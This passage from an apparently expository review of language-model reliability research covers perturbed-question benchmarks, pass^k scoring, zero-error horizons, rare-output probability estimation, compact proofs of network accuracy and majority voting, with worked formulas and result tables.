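Later work casts the most doubt on the result with irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy again fell sharply. But when GPT-5.5 checked the added clauses, it judged only 117 of them irrelevant, and on those questions accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

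It may therefore have been reasonable for the models to treat a detail as relevant. However, the same clauses may confuse both an AI checker and the models under test, and the filter would then remove exactly the questions that expose the fault. Having people check the questions would settle this better.

### Random-variable questions

Hong, Wu and colleagues checked the numbers in each template by hand to try to keep the variants as hard as the originals (*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, AAAI 2026). Their test has 230 templates with five variants each. Half the templates come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and half from programming exercises that the researchers rewrote as mathematics questions. The table gives results for the MATH half.

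| Model | Original questions | Average over variants | All five variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| o1-preview | 80.9% | 75.8% | 42.6% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview differ by less than a point in average accuracy, but by almost 15 points when a model must answer all five variants of a question correctly. GPT-4o's errors were concentrated in fewer templates than o1-preview's.

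Some of the drop in accuracy from the original questions to their variants may come from flaws in the test. Each of the eight best models had six to ten MATH templates where it got the original right and at least four of the five variants wrong. These counts would probably vary more if memorised answers were the only cause, because the models differ so much in overall accuracy. Faulty templates could explain the similar counts, and so could the scoring program, which required an exact text match and would therefore reject a correct answer with different rounding. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

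### Agreement without correctness

Some researchers measure whether a model's answers to different versions of a question agree with each other, whether or not they are right. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) defines the consistency rate as the share of pairs of answers that match. If a model answers 12, 12, 12 and 15 to four equivalent versions of a question, three of the six pairs match, so its consistency rate is 50%. The rate is the same whether the correct answer is 12 or 15.

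A model can give consistent answers and still have low accuracy. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran nine open models with five random seeds on two multiple-choice tests. The smallest, Qwen2-7B, was among the least accurate but had the highest consistency rates, 95.8% and 92.5%. Accuracy also depended on the order of the answer choices. Llama-3.1 405B beat the 70B version by one point with one order (70.5% to 69.5%) and by 12 points with another (75% to 63%).

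Training can increase agreement without making a model much better at handling variants. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University asked models to solve word problems by writing short Python programs. If only the numbers in a problem change, a model that understands it should write the same program with different numbers. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K problems with correct programs, then tested them on 1,121 original problems and 6,701 variants. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

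| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Average accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 431 problems | 212 problems |
| Original wrong, at least one variant right | 167 problems | 87 problems |

(The last two rows come from a scoring method that also counts answers with rounding errors as correct.) Both kinds of mixed result became about half as common, so the model's answers were more uniform within each family. But the gap between originals and variants hardly changed.

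The model's results became more uniform after fine-tuning partly because it failed every version of more problems. Before fine-tuning, it got about 184 original problems wrong but solved at least one variant of 91% of them. Afterwards, it got about 132 wrong and solved at least one variant of only 66%. The researchers read through 20 families that the model now failed consistently and found that it often repeated one error, or a small set of errors, across the variants.

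The gains also did not carry over to MATH problems, or to GSM8K problems when the model reasoned in ordinary text instead of code.

The size of the gap is uncertain because about 8% of the GSM8K variants have wrong reference answers, which would lower even a perfect model's score on the variants by about eight points. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty items changed the gaps only modestly. Their "all-variants accuracy" is an average over variants, so scoring well on it is much easier than getting every variant right.

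### Humanity's First Exam

These template tests mostly used older models, and few combined question variants with repeated runs. Google DeepMind combined the two in tests of current models in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026).

Kelly and colleagues started with 321 elementary questions. One showed a sentence in coloured letters and asked for the colour of the second letter of each word. Each question had to be answerable without expertise, and at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to fail it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, layout or other details, and often the answer, and kept only those that at least one model also failed.

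Each family of questions in the test has one original and three variants. Four people answered each original question using only pen and paper, and a family stayed in the test only if at least three of them were right. After an audit for ambiguous or faulty questions, 136 families (544 prompts) remained. Of these families, 79 include images.

Eighteen models answered each prompt six times without tools. The main score is family pass^4, the chance that a model gets all 16 draws right, four on each of the four prompts. If the model is right on $c_j$ of its six runs on prompt $j$, the estimate for the family is

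$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A single error in a model's 24 runs lowers its score for that family from 100% to $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{5}{15}$, or 33%.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | All 16 draws right | Mathematical and algorithmic families | Vision families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
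| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
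| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

In the last two columns, all 16 draws must also be right. The top five models score within about two points of each other on single tries. On all 16 draws, they are 12 points apart and average 85.8%.

Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its runs, and its family score would have been 4.4 points higher if those refusals had counted as correct.

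### What remains of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors

GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single tries right. If it had the same chance of success on every prompt, it would get four tries in a row right $0.978^4$, or 91.5%, of the time. The measured figure is 97.5%, so most of its errors must be repeated failures on the same prompts.

Its pass@4 is 97.9%. Together, the scores are consistent with a model that fails about 11 of the 544 prompts on every run and almost never fails the others. Those 11 prompts would account for 66 of its roughly 73 wrong answers. GPT-6 Luna is much less consistent, with a pass@4 of 85.4% and a pass^4 of 60.9%. On about a quarter of prompts, four tries would include both a success and a failure.

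This affects how to interpret the paper's main result. Kelly and colleagues define the family reliability gap as the chance of at least one success in the 16 draws, which is close to 100% for every model, minus family pass^4. They conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do elementary tasks but fail to use it consistently. However, a model that always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth adds just as much to this gap as one that fails at random. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point gap seems to come from prompts it always fails, and it may well lack the ability to solve those few prompts.

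It is hard to predict which prompt in a family a model will fail. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, and that prompt was no more likely to be the original question than any one of the variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined.

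When models from three companies all fail the same variant, something about that variant, such as a detail of its image, probably makes it harder for them. Although the four prompts in a family follow the same logic and people may find them equally easy, some are harder for the models than others.

### More reasoning helps with text, less with images

Most providers let users choose how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kelly and colleagues compared the lowest and highest settings. Each cell shows the share of families in which the model got all 16 draws right, first at the lowest setting and then at the highest.

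| Model | All families | Mathematical and algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% → 67.6% | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% → 85.8% | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |

With more reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its pass@4 stayed at 97.9%. The extra reasoning therefore removed most of its inconsistent errors but left the consistent ones. Its average reasoning length rose only from 14 tokens to 204. Gemini 4 Neon was already consistent at low effort and did not improve overall.

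About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition.

The smallest models made most of the mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the causes of the errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, it gave the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to images.

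### How severe is the test?

Every prompt was included in the test partly because some model had failed it, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday elementary questions. All 18 models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. The selection is less unfair to the 16 models that came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. But new models often share weaknesses with the older ones used for the selection, particularly with images.

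Requiring 16 successes also lowers any single-try score that is below 100%. A model with an independent 1% error rate on every draw would get all 16 right only 85.1% of the time, about the average of the top five. To reach 99%, it would need an error rate of about 0.06% per draw. This strict requirement suits a company that runs the same simple check thousands of times a day, but the single-try score is more useful to someone who asks one question and can see whether the answer is sensible.

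People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that stayed in the test, which is lower than the single-try accuracy of the top 12 models on the full set. Even this figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had removed the questions that two or more of the four raters got wrong. Someone who made independent errors at this rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The researchers did not measure how people do on repeated tries or on the variants, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

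People and models also find different questions hard. On all 315 original questions, before the researchers removed any, people scored lowest on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and highest on vision questions (84%). On the originals kept in the final test, the models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision questions. Three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Thirteen of the 18 models scored lower on the 86 families whose original question all four people had solved than on the other 50 families.

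## Finding or ruling out the worst case

A model that answers 10,000 random questions without an error could still have an error rate of 3 in 10,000. More tests lower that figure but never bring it to zero. People who need very low error rates therefore also use other methods, such as testing every input up to some size or proving facts about the trained network.

### What a clean test record shows

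Suppose a model gets a random question wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that it answers $n$ independent questions without an error is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If this chance is below 5%, a tester who sees no errors can reject that error rate with 95% confidence. The highest error rate that the tester cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-\varepsilon) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

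For small $\varepsilon$, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is almost exactly $-\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon \approx 3/n$. The table shows how many tests in a row a model must pass before we can rule out a given error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
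| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

A single error raises the 95% bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If a developer retrains the model to remove that error, the bound for the retrained model has to come from new tests.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tests came from. For example, testing a model on random sums without finding an error gives almost no evidence about how it handles sums with a full carry chain. The bound is still valid for a user whose sums are also random, because that user will hardly ever meet such a chain.

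Aircraft software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To confirm that rate, a test would have to run for three times as long without a failure. They also examined a popular shortcut, running several separately written versions of a program and assuming that they fail independently. Testing cannot confirm that independence at such low failure rates either.

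Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. Similarly, if every error rate seems equally likely beforehand, a model that has answered all $n$ test questions correctly has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ of getting the next $m$ right, which is about one half when $m = n$.

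Language models are easier to test than aircraft because they can answer many questions in parallel. Three billion tests would take 35 days at a thousand answers a second. But they would cost $300,000 at a hundredth of a cent per answer, and a program would have to check every answer.

### Testing every input up to a size

If a task has few enough inputs, a tester can run all of them. The zero-error horizon is the largest size that the model reaches without an error:

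$$\text{ZEH}(M) = \max\{\,n : M(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ with } |x| \le n\,\}.$$

An invented parity model shows how to work out a worst case by hand. It answers "odd" if a string of bits contains exactly one 1, and "even" otherwise.

| Length | Number of strings | Strings the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 8 | 111 |

The string 111 has three ones, so the right answer is "odd", but the model answers "even". Its horizon is therefore 2, although it is right on 13 of the 14 strings.

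In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had some very short horizons when it answered without visible reasoning.

| Task | Zero-error horizon | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two whole numbers | 126 | A product whose larger factor is 127 |
| Parity of a string of bits | 4 | 11000 |
| Deciding whether parentheses balance | 10 | Five opening parentheses followed by six closing ones |
| Graph colouring (linked points must differ in colour) | 4 | A graph of size 5 |

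Horizons for different tasks are not directly comparable. The multiplication horizon of 126 covers 15,876 products ($126^2$), while the parity horizon of 4 covers only 30 strings.

The results probably also understate what the model could do with written reasoning, which made GPT-6.2 Astra far more consistent on the mathematical and algorithmic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Equal accuracy, different horizons

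Exhaustive tests of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, show how far horizons and accuracy can diverge. Models of seven sizes multiplied every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 99, a total of 9,801 products.

| Parameters | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers that were off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 2,360 | 75.9% | 78% |
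| 3 billion | 2,032 | 79.3% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 668 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 14 billion | 287 | 97.1% | 87% |
| 32 billion | 140 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 72 billion | 141 | 98.6% | 90% |

The two largest models made almost the same number of errors, but the 32-billion model has a horizon of 33 and the 72-billion model a horizon of 42. The 3-billion model is more accurate than the 1.5-billion model but has a shorter horizon. The smallest model got more than half the products right, yet its horizon is 0 because it failed on 1 × 1.

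The horizons of the largest models show that their errors fall mostly on larger numbers. If each product had the same 1.4% chance of being wrong, a model would have about a 50% chance of making an error by size 7, since there are 49 products up to that size. It would reach 33 only about once in six million tries.

One explanation is that small models recall products from their training data, while larger ones increasingly calculate them. The small models were clearly more accurate on products that appear often in C4, a large collection of web text, and this link weakened as the models grew. The larger models also lost relatively more accuracy when a product involved a carry, as a system that calculates might. The last column of the table fits this explanation too. A model that gives 1006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986 has the units digit right, and people make similar mistakes in long multiplication.

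Results from newer small models make that last piece of evidence look weaker. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them on every product of two numbers with up to two digits each, and on samples of larger products. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A carry that is off by one would change the digit by one and so flip its parity. Such a carry does not explain answers that are wrong by 20 or 40, which count as near misses in the table above.

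Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models, so it may be only weak evidence about language models in general. They found another case in which the smaller model did better, with Qwen3.5-0.8B getting 60.8% of all the products right and Qwen3.5-2B getting 56.4%.

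### The cost and limits of exhaustive tests

Doubling the range of both factors in a multiplication test quadruples the number of products to check. Parity is worse, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings. There are about 2 million strings of up to 20 bits and 2 billion of up to 30.

A tester can check 28 × 43 = 1204 in one pass through the network instead of four by giving the model the whole line at once and seeing whether its top choice for each digit of the answer is correct. Different products also begin with the same text, such as "28 ×", which the computer needs to process only once. Together, these methods made the test up to about ten times faster. A tenfold speedup lets a multiplication test cover numbers about three times as large, but it lets a parity test cover strings only three bits longer.

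An exhaustive test of this kind also varies only the input. It uses one prompt wording and greedy decoding, so another wording could give a different horizon. With random decoding, a model that is wrong once in 10,000 tries on every input would get a different horizon each time someone ran the test.

Because a single error decides the result, a single grading fault can decide it too. For example, a grading program that rejected "1,204" because of the comma would end the test there. The horizon also doesn't measure accuracy beyond that point. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has a horizon of 42, but it still got 98.2% of the remaining products right.

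The closest measure for a wide range of newer models is a counting test. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave more than a hundred model variants a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it had. They tested 16 random lengths within a range and moved on to longer lists if the error stayed below 5%. Every model had a limit far below the length of text it could accept, though newer models often had higher limits.

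The failures were usually abrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted exactly up to its limit and then gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. Models with reasoning turned on often used several times as many tokens without counting much further, and some did worse.

Dai and Fan tested only a sample of lengths, so their limits are not zero-error horizons. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a later version of the paper, measures the effect of sampling. When the researchers used only every second test, the first wrong answer came a median of 4 items later, and 12 items later on average, because the thinner sample skipped some of the failures. They therefore define the limit as the point where a model stops being right most of the time, which moved by a median of only one item. That definition is more stable, but by design it does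 not count a fall from 100% to 95%, which a search for rare errors is meant to find.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

If an error is much rarer than one in $n$, $n$ tests will almost always miss it. The result looks the same whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to tell such rates apart without running billions of tests.

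They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probability of each possible next token, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. For each kind of input, they then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

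One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{rare output}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{rare output}\}\right].$$

Suppose a model fails only on a string of 20 ones. Among random strings of 20 bits, this happens about once in a million. If a tester makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 12% of the strings will be all ones, so a hundred tests should include about 12 failures. To correct for the changed probabilities, the tester weights each failure by $0.5^{20}/0.9^{20}$, or about 8 in a million. The estimated failure rate is then, on average, 12% of 8 in a million, or about one in a million, which is the correct rate.

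The tester in this example knew which strings to favour, but Wu and Hilton used the network itself to find them. One of their methods calculates how much each possible token tends to raise the score of the rare output, then makes the helpful tokens more common. Another repeatedly changes one token in a whole input, favouring changes that raise the score, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

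The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal values just before the output, and estimates how often such values would produce the rare token. It can do this without finding a single failure. The better of two versions splits each set of values into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 runs give more than 4 billion artificial cases. If the parts are related, the estimate will be wrong.

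Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that recombines internal values. Fitting a simple bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Even so, Wu and Hilton see promise in methods that do not search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

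*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited the same models and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failures and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining internal values gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates to deal with the zeros, but they fitted the adjustment using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

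Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be treated as six successive events, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many sets of internal values and keeps the tenth, say, that come closest to producing the rare token. It copies these, changes the copies slightly while keeping them within that cutoff, and again keeps the closest tenth. When the token becomes the model's top choice, the estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step.

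These estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method is best depends on how much an underestimate matters. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton measured the loss as

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. By this measure, the method that tends to overestimate beat the new one. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method won on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

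All this work concerns a single output token from a model with at most four layers, on inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. An error in a long calculation depends on many output tokens in a row, and the words in real prompts are not independent.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whole answers from deployed models, aiming to predict from a few hundred test queries what would happen over many thousands. A query that doesn't produce a certain behaviour in one try may still have a small chance of producing it. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and estimate how large it will be for the worst query in a bigger set.

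Their method uses a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the ten worst test queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. The left side is then 9.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so it shrinks by a quarter each time $n$ grows tenfold. The formula predicts 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

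They tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with queries seeking dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a small test without forecasting would often suggest no risk at all. The chance of at least one failure can also be high when each query is very unlikely to cause one. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

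Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the worst queries continue a trend visible in the less bad ones. The second assumption seems plausible for harmful requests, where some wordings work slightly better than others. It fails for a model that is perfect on ordinary sums and always wrong on long carry chains, because its results on ordinary sums show no trend towards failure.

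Estimating each query's probability of a bad answer takes the most computation, and importance sampling can reduce this too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the random variation in a model's answers to a fixed query. They altered the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to match the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly running the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

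Their results also show that a single run reveals little. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with greedy decoding, but its figure with sampling was 64%. Harmless-looking rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

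### Proving that a network is accurate

None of the estimates above is a guarantee. A proof could give one, because a trained network's weights are numbers and its output follows from them by arithmetic. The difficulty is finding a proof that is shorter than running the network on every input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, attempted this for a very simple task, naming the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different random seed. Each model had one attention head and none of the other processing layers that language models normally have. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

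Each theorem has the form "this network is right on at least a fraction $b$ of all possible inputs". The simplest proof is to run the network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of possible values, and even faster for longer lists.

To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks find the maximum. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller number. The network then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

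This structure lets one check cover many inputs. In the list 5, 20, 60, 31, for example, the last number matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position. The network takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions, so the effect of having both a 5 and a 20 lies between the effects of two 5s and two 20s. If the network is right on every arrangement of the simpler lists, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 20, 20, 60, 31, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

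Other proofs use more of the explanation and require even less checking. The table gives average results for four of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat groups of smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
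| The same, without a refinement for adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it fails to cover 4.7% of the inputs, or about 790,000 lists, and the networks get only about 13,000 lists wrong on average. The networks are right on the rest of those 790,000, but the proof cannot show it.

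The refinement in the table shows where such losses come from. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number $y$. The parts are 10 and 0 when $y$ is 1, and 0 and 10 when $y$ is 2, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it uses $y = 2$ for the first part and $y = 1$ for the second. The refinement moves the portion of the second part that depends on $y$ into the first before taking the worst cases, which recovers the full 10. For the real networks, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably increasing the work.

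Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with. A description such as "attention is stronger on larger numbers" leaves out many tiny effects in the weights, which mostly cancel out in practice. A thousand effects of size 0.01, with random signs, typically add up to about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. If the right answer scores 5 higher than the next one, the network is safe in practice, but the proof can't rule out a mistake.

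Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in their single-layer networks. The attention scores followed one main pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. The closer a network was to that pattern, the better the guarantee a short proof could give. But the scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and when the researchers simplified each table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a deeper network, errors can also build up from layer to layer.

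This makes it hard to extend the method to the addition networks that Quirke and colleagues explained, let alone to a large language model. Gross and colleagues confirmed their results on another 604 networks for lists of different lengths, but all had the same simple design. They list larger models and more complex tasks as future work.

They also suggest giving up strict guarantees and assuming that unexplained errors behave in a typical way. Wu and Hilton did something close to this when they treated two parts of a network's internal values as independent. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method that takes the idea further. It calculates how values spread through a wide network without running any samples, and it can estimate the chance of rare outputs better than sampling does. So far it applies only to untrained networks with random weights.

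## Ways to reduce inconsistent errors in deployed systems

Training on rare inputs and allowing more reasoning both reduced errors in the experiments described earlier, but neither removed all of them. A company that uses a language model usually cannot change the model, but it can build a more reliable system around it. The company can ask the model the same question several times, split the work into small steps, pass calculations to a program, check the answers or let the system decline to answer. Which of these helps depends mainly on whether the errors change from run to run.

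### Majority voting

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question several times with random decoding and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each call is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Five votes give the wrong result only if at least three of them are wrong:

$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.0086.$$

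The error rate falls from 10% to about 0.9%, but only on questions the model gets right 90% of the time. The table compares these with questions the model gets right less often.

| Chance that one call is right | After 5 votes | After 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting makes the model more consistent on every question, including those it usually gets wrong, unless its top answers are equally likely. With many votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. A model that always solves 80% of questions and guesses between two answers on the rest has 90% accuracy, and voting leaves it at 90%.

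When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are widely scattered. It also cites an early success in which 40 votes raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

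Voting works less well when a model's wrong answers coincide, and reasoning makes them coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, taking eight answers to each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

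Reasoning also left fewer problems for voting to fix. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. In a wider comparison of eight models on the same mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

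A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the errors of any two votes have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. The paper considers giving each voter a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and concludes that this does not solve the problem.

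Taking a vote among different models may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the shortfall probably came from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

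### A million steps without an error

Voting is more effective on small steps, because a model is more likely to get each one right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on small steps to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return one move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call.

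For each move, the system collected votes until one answer was three ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

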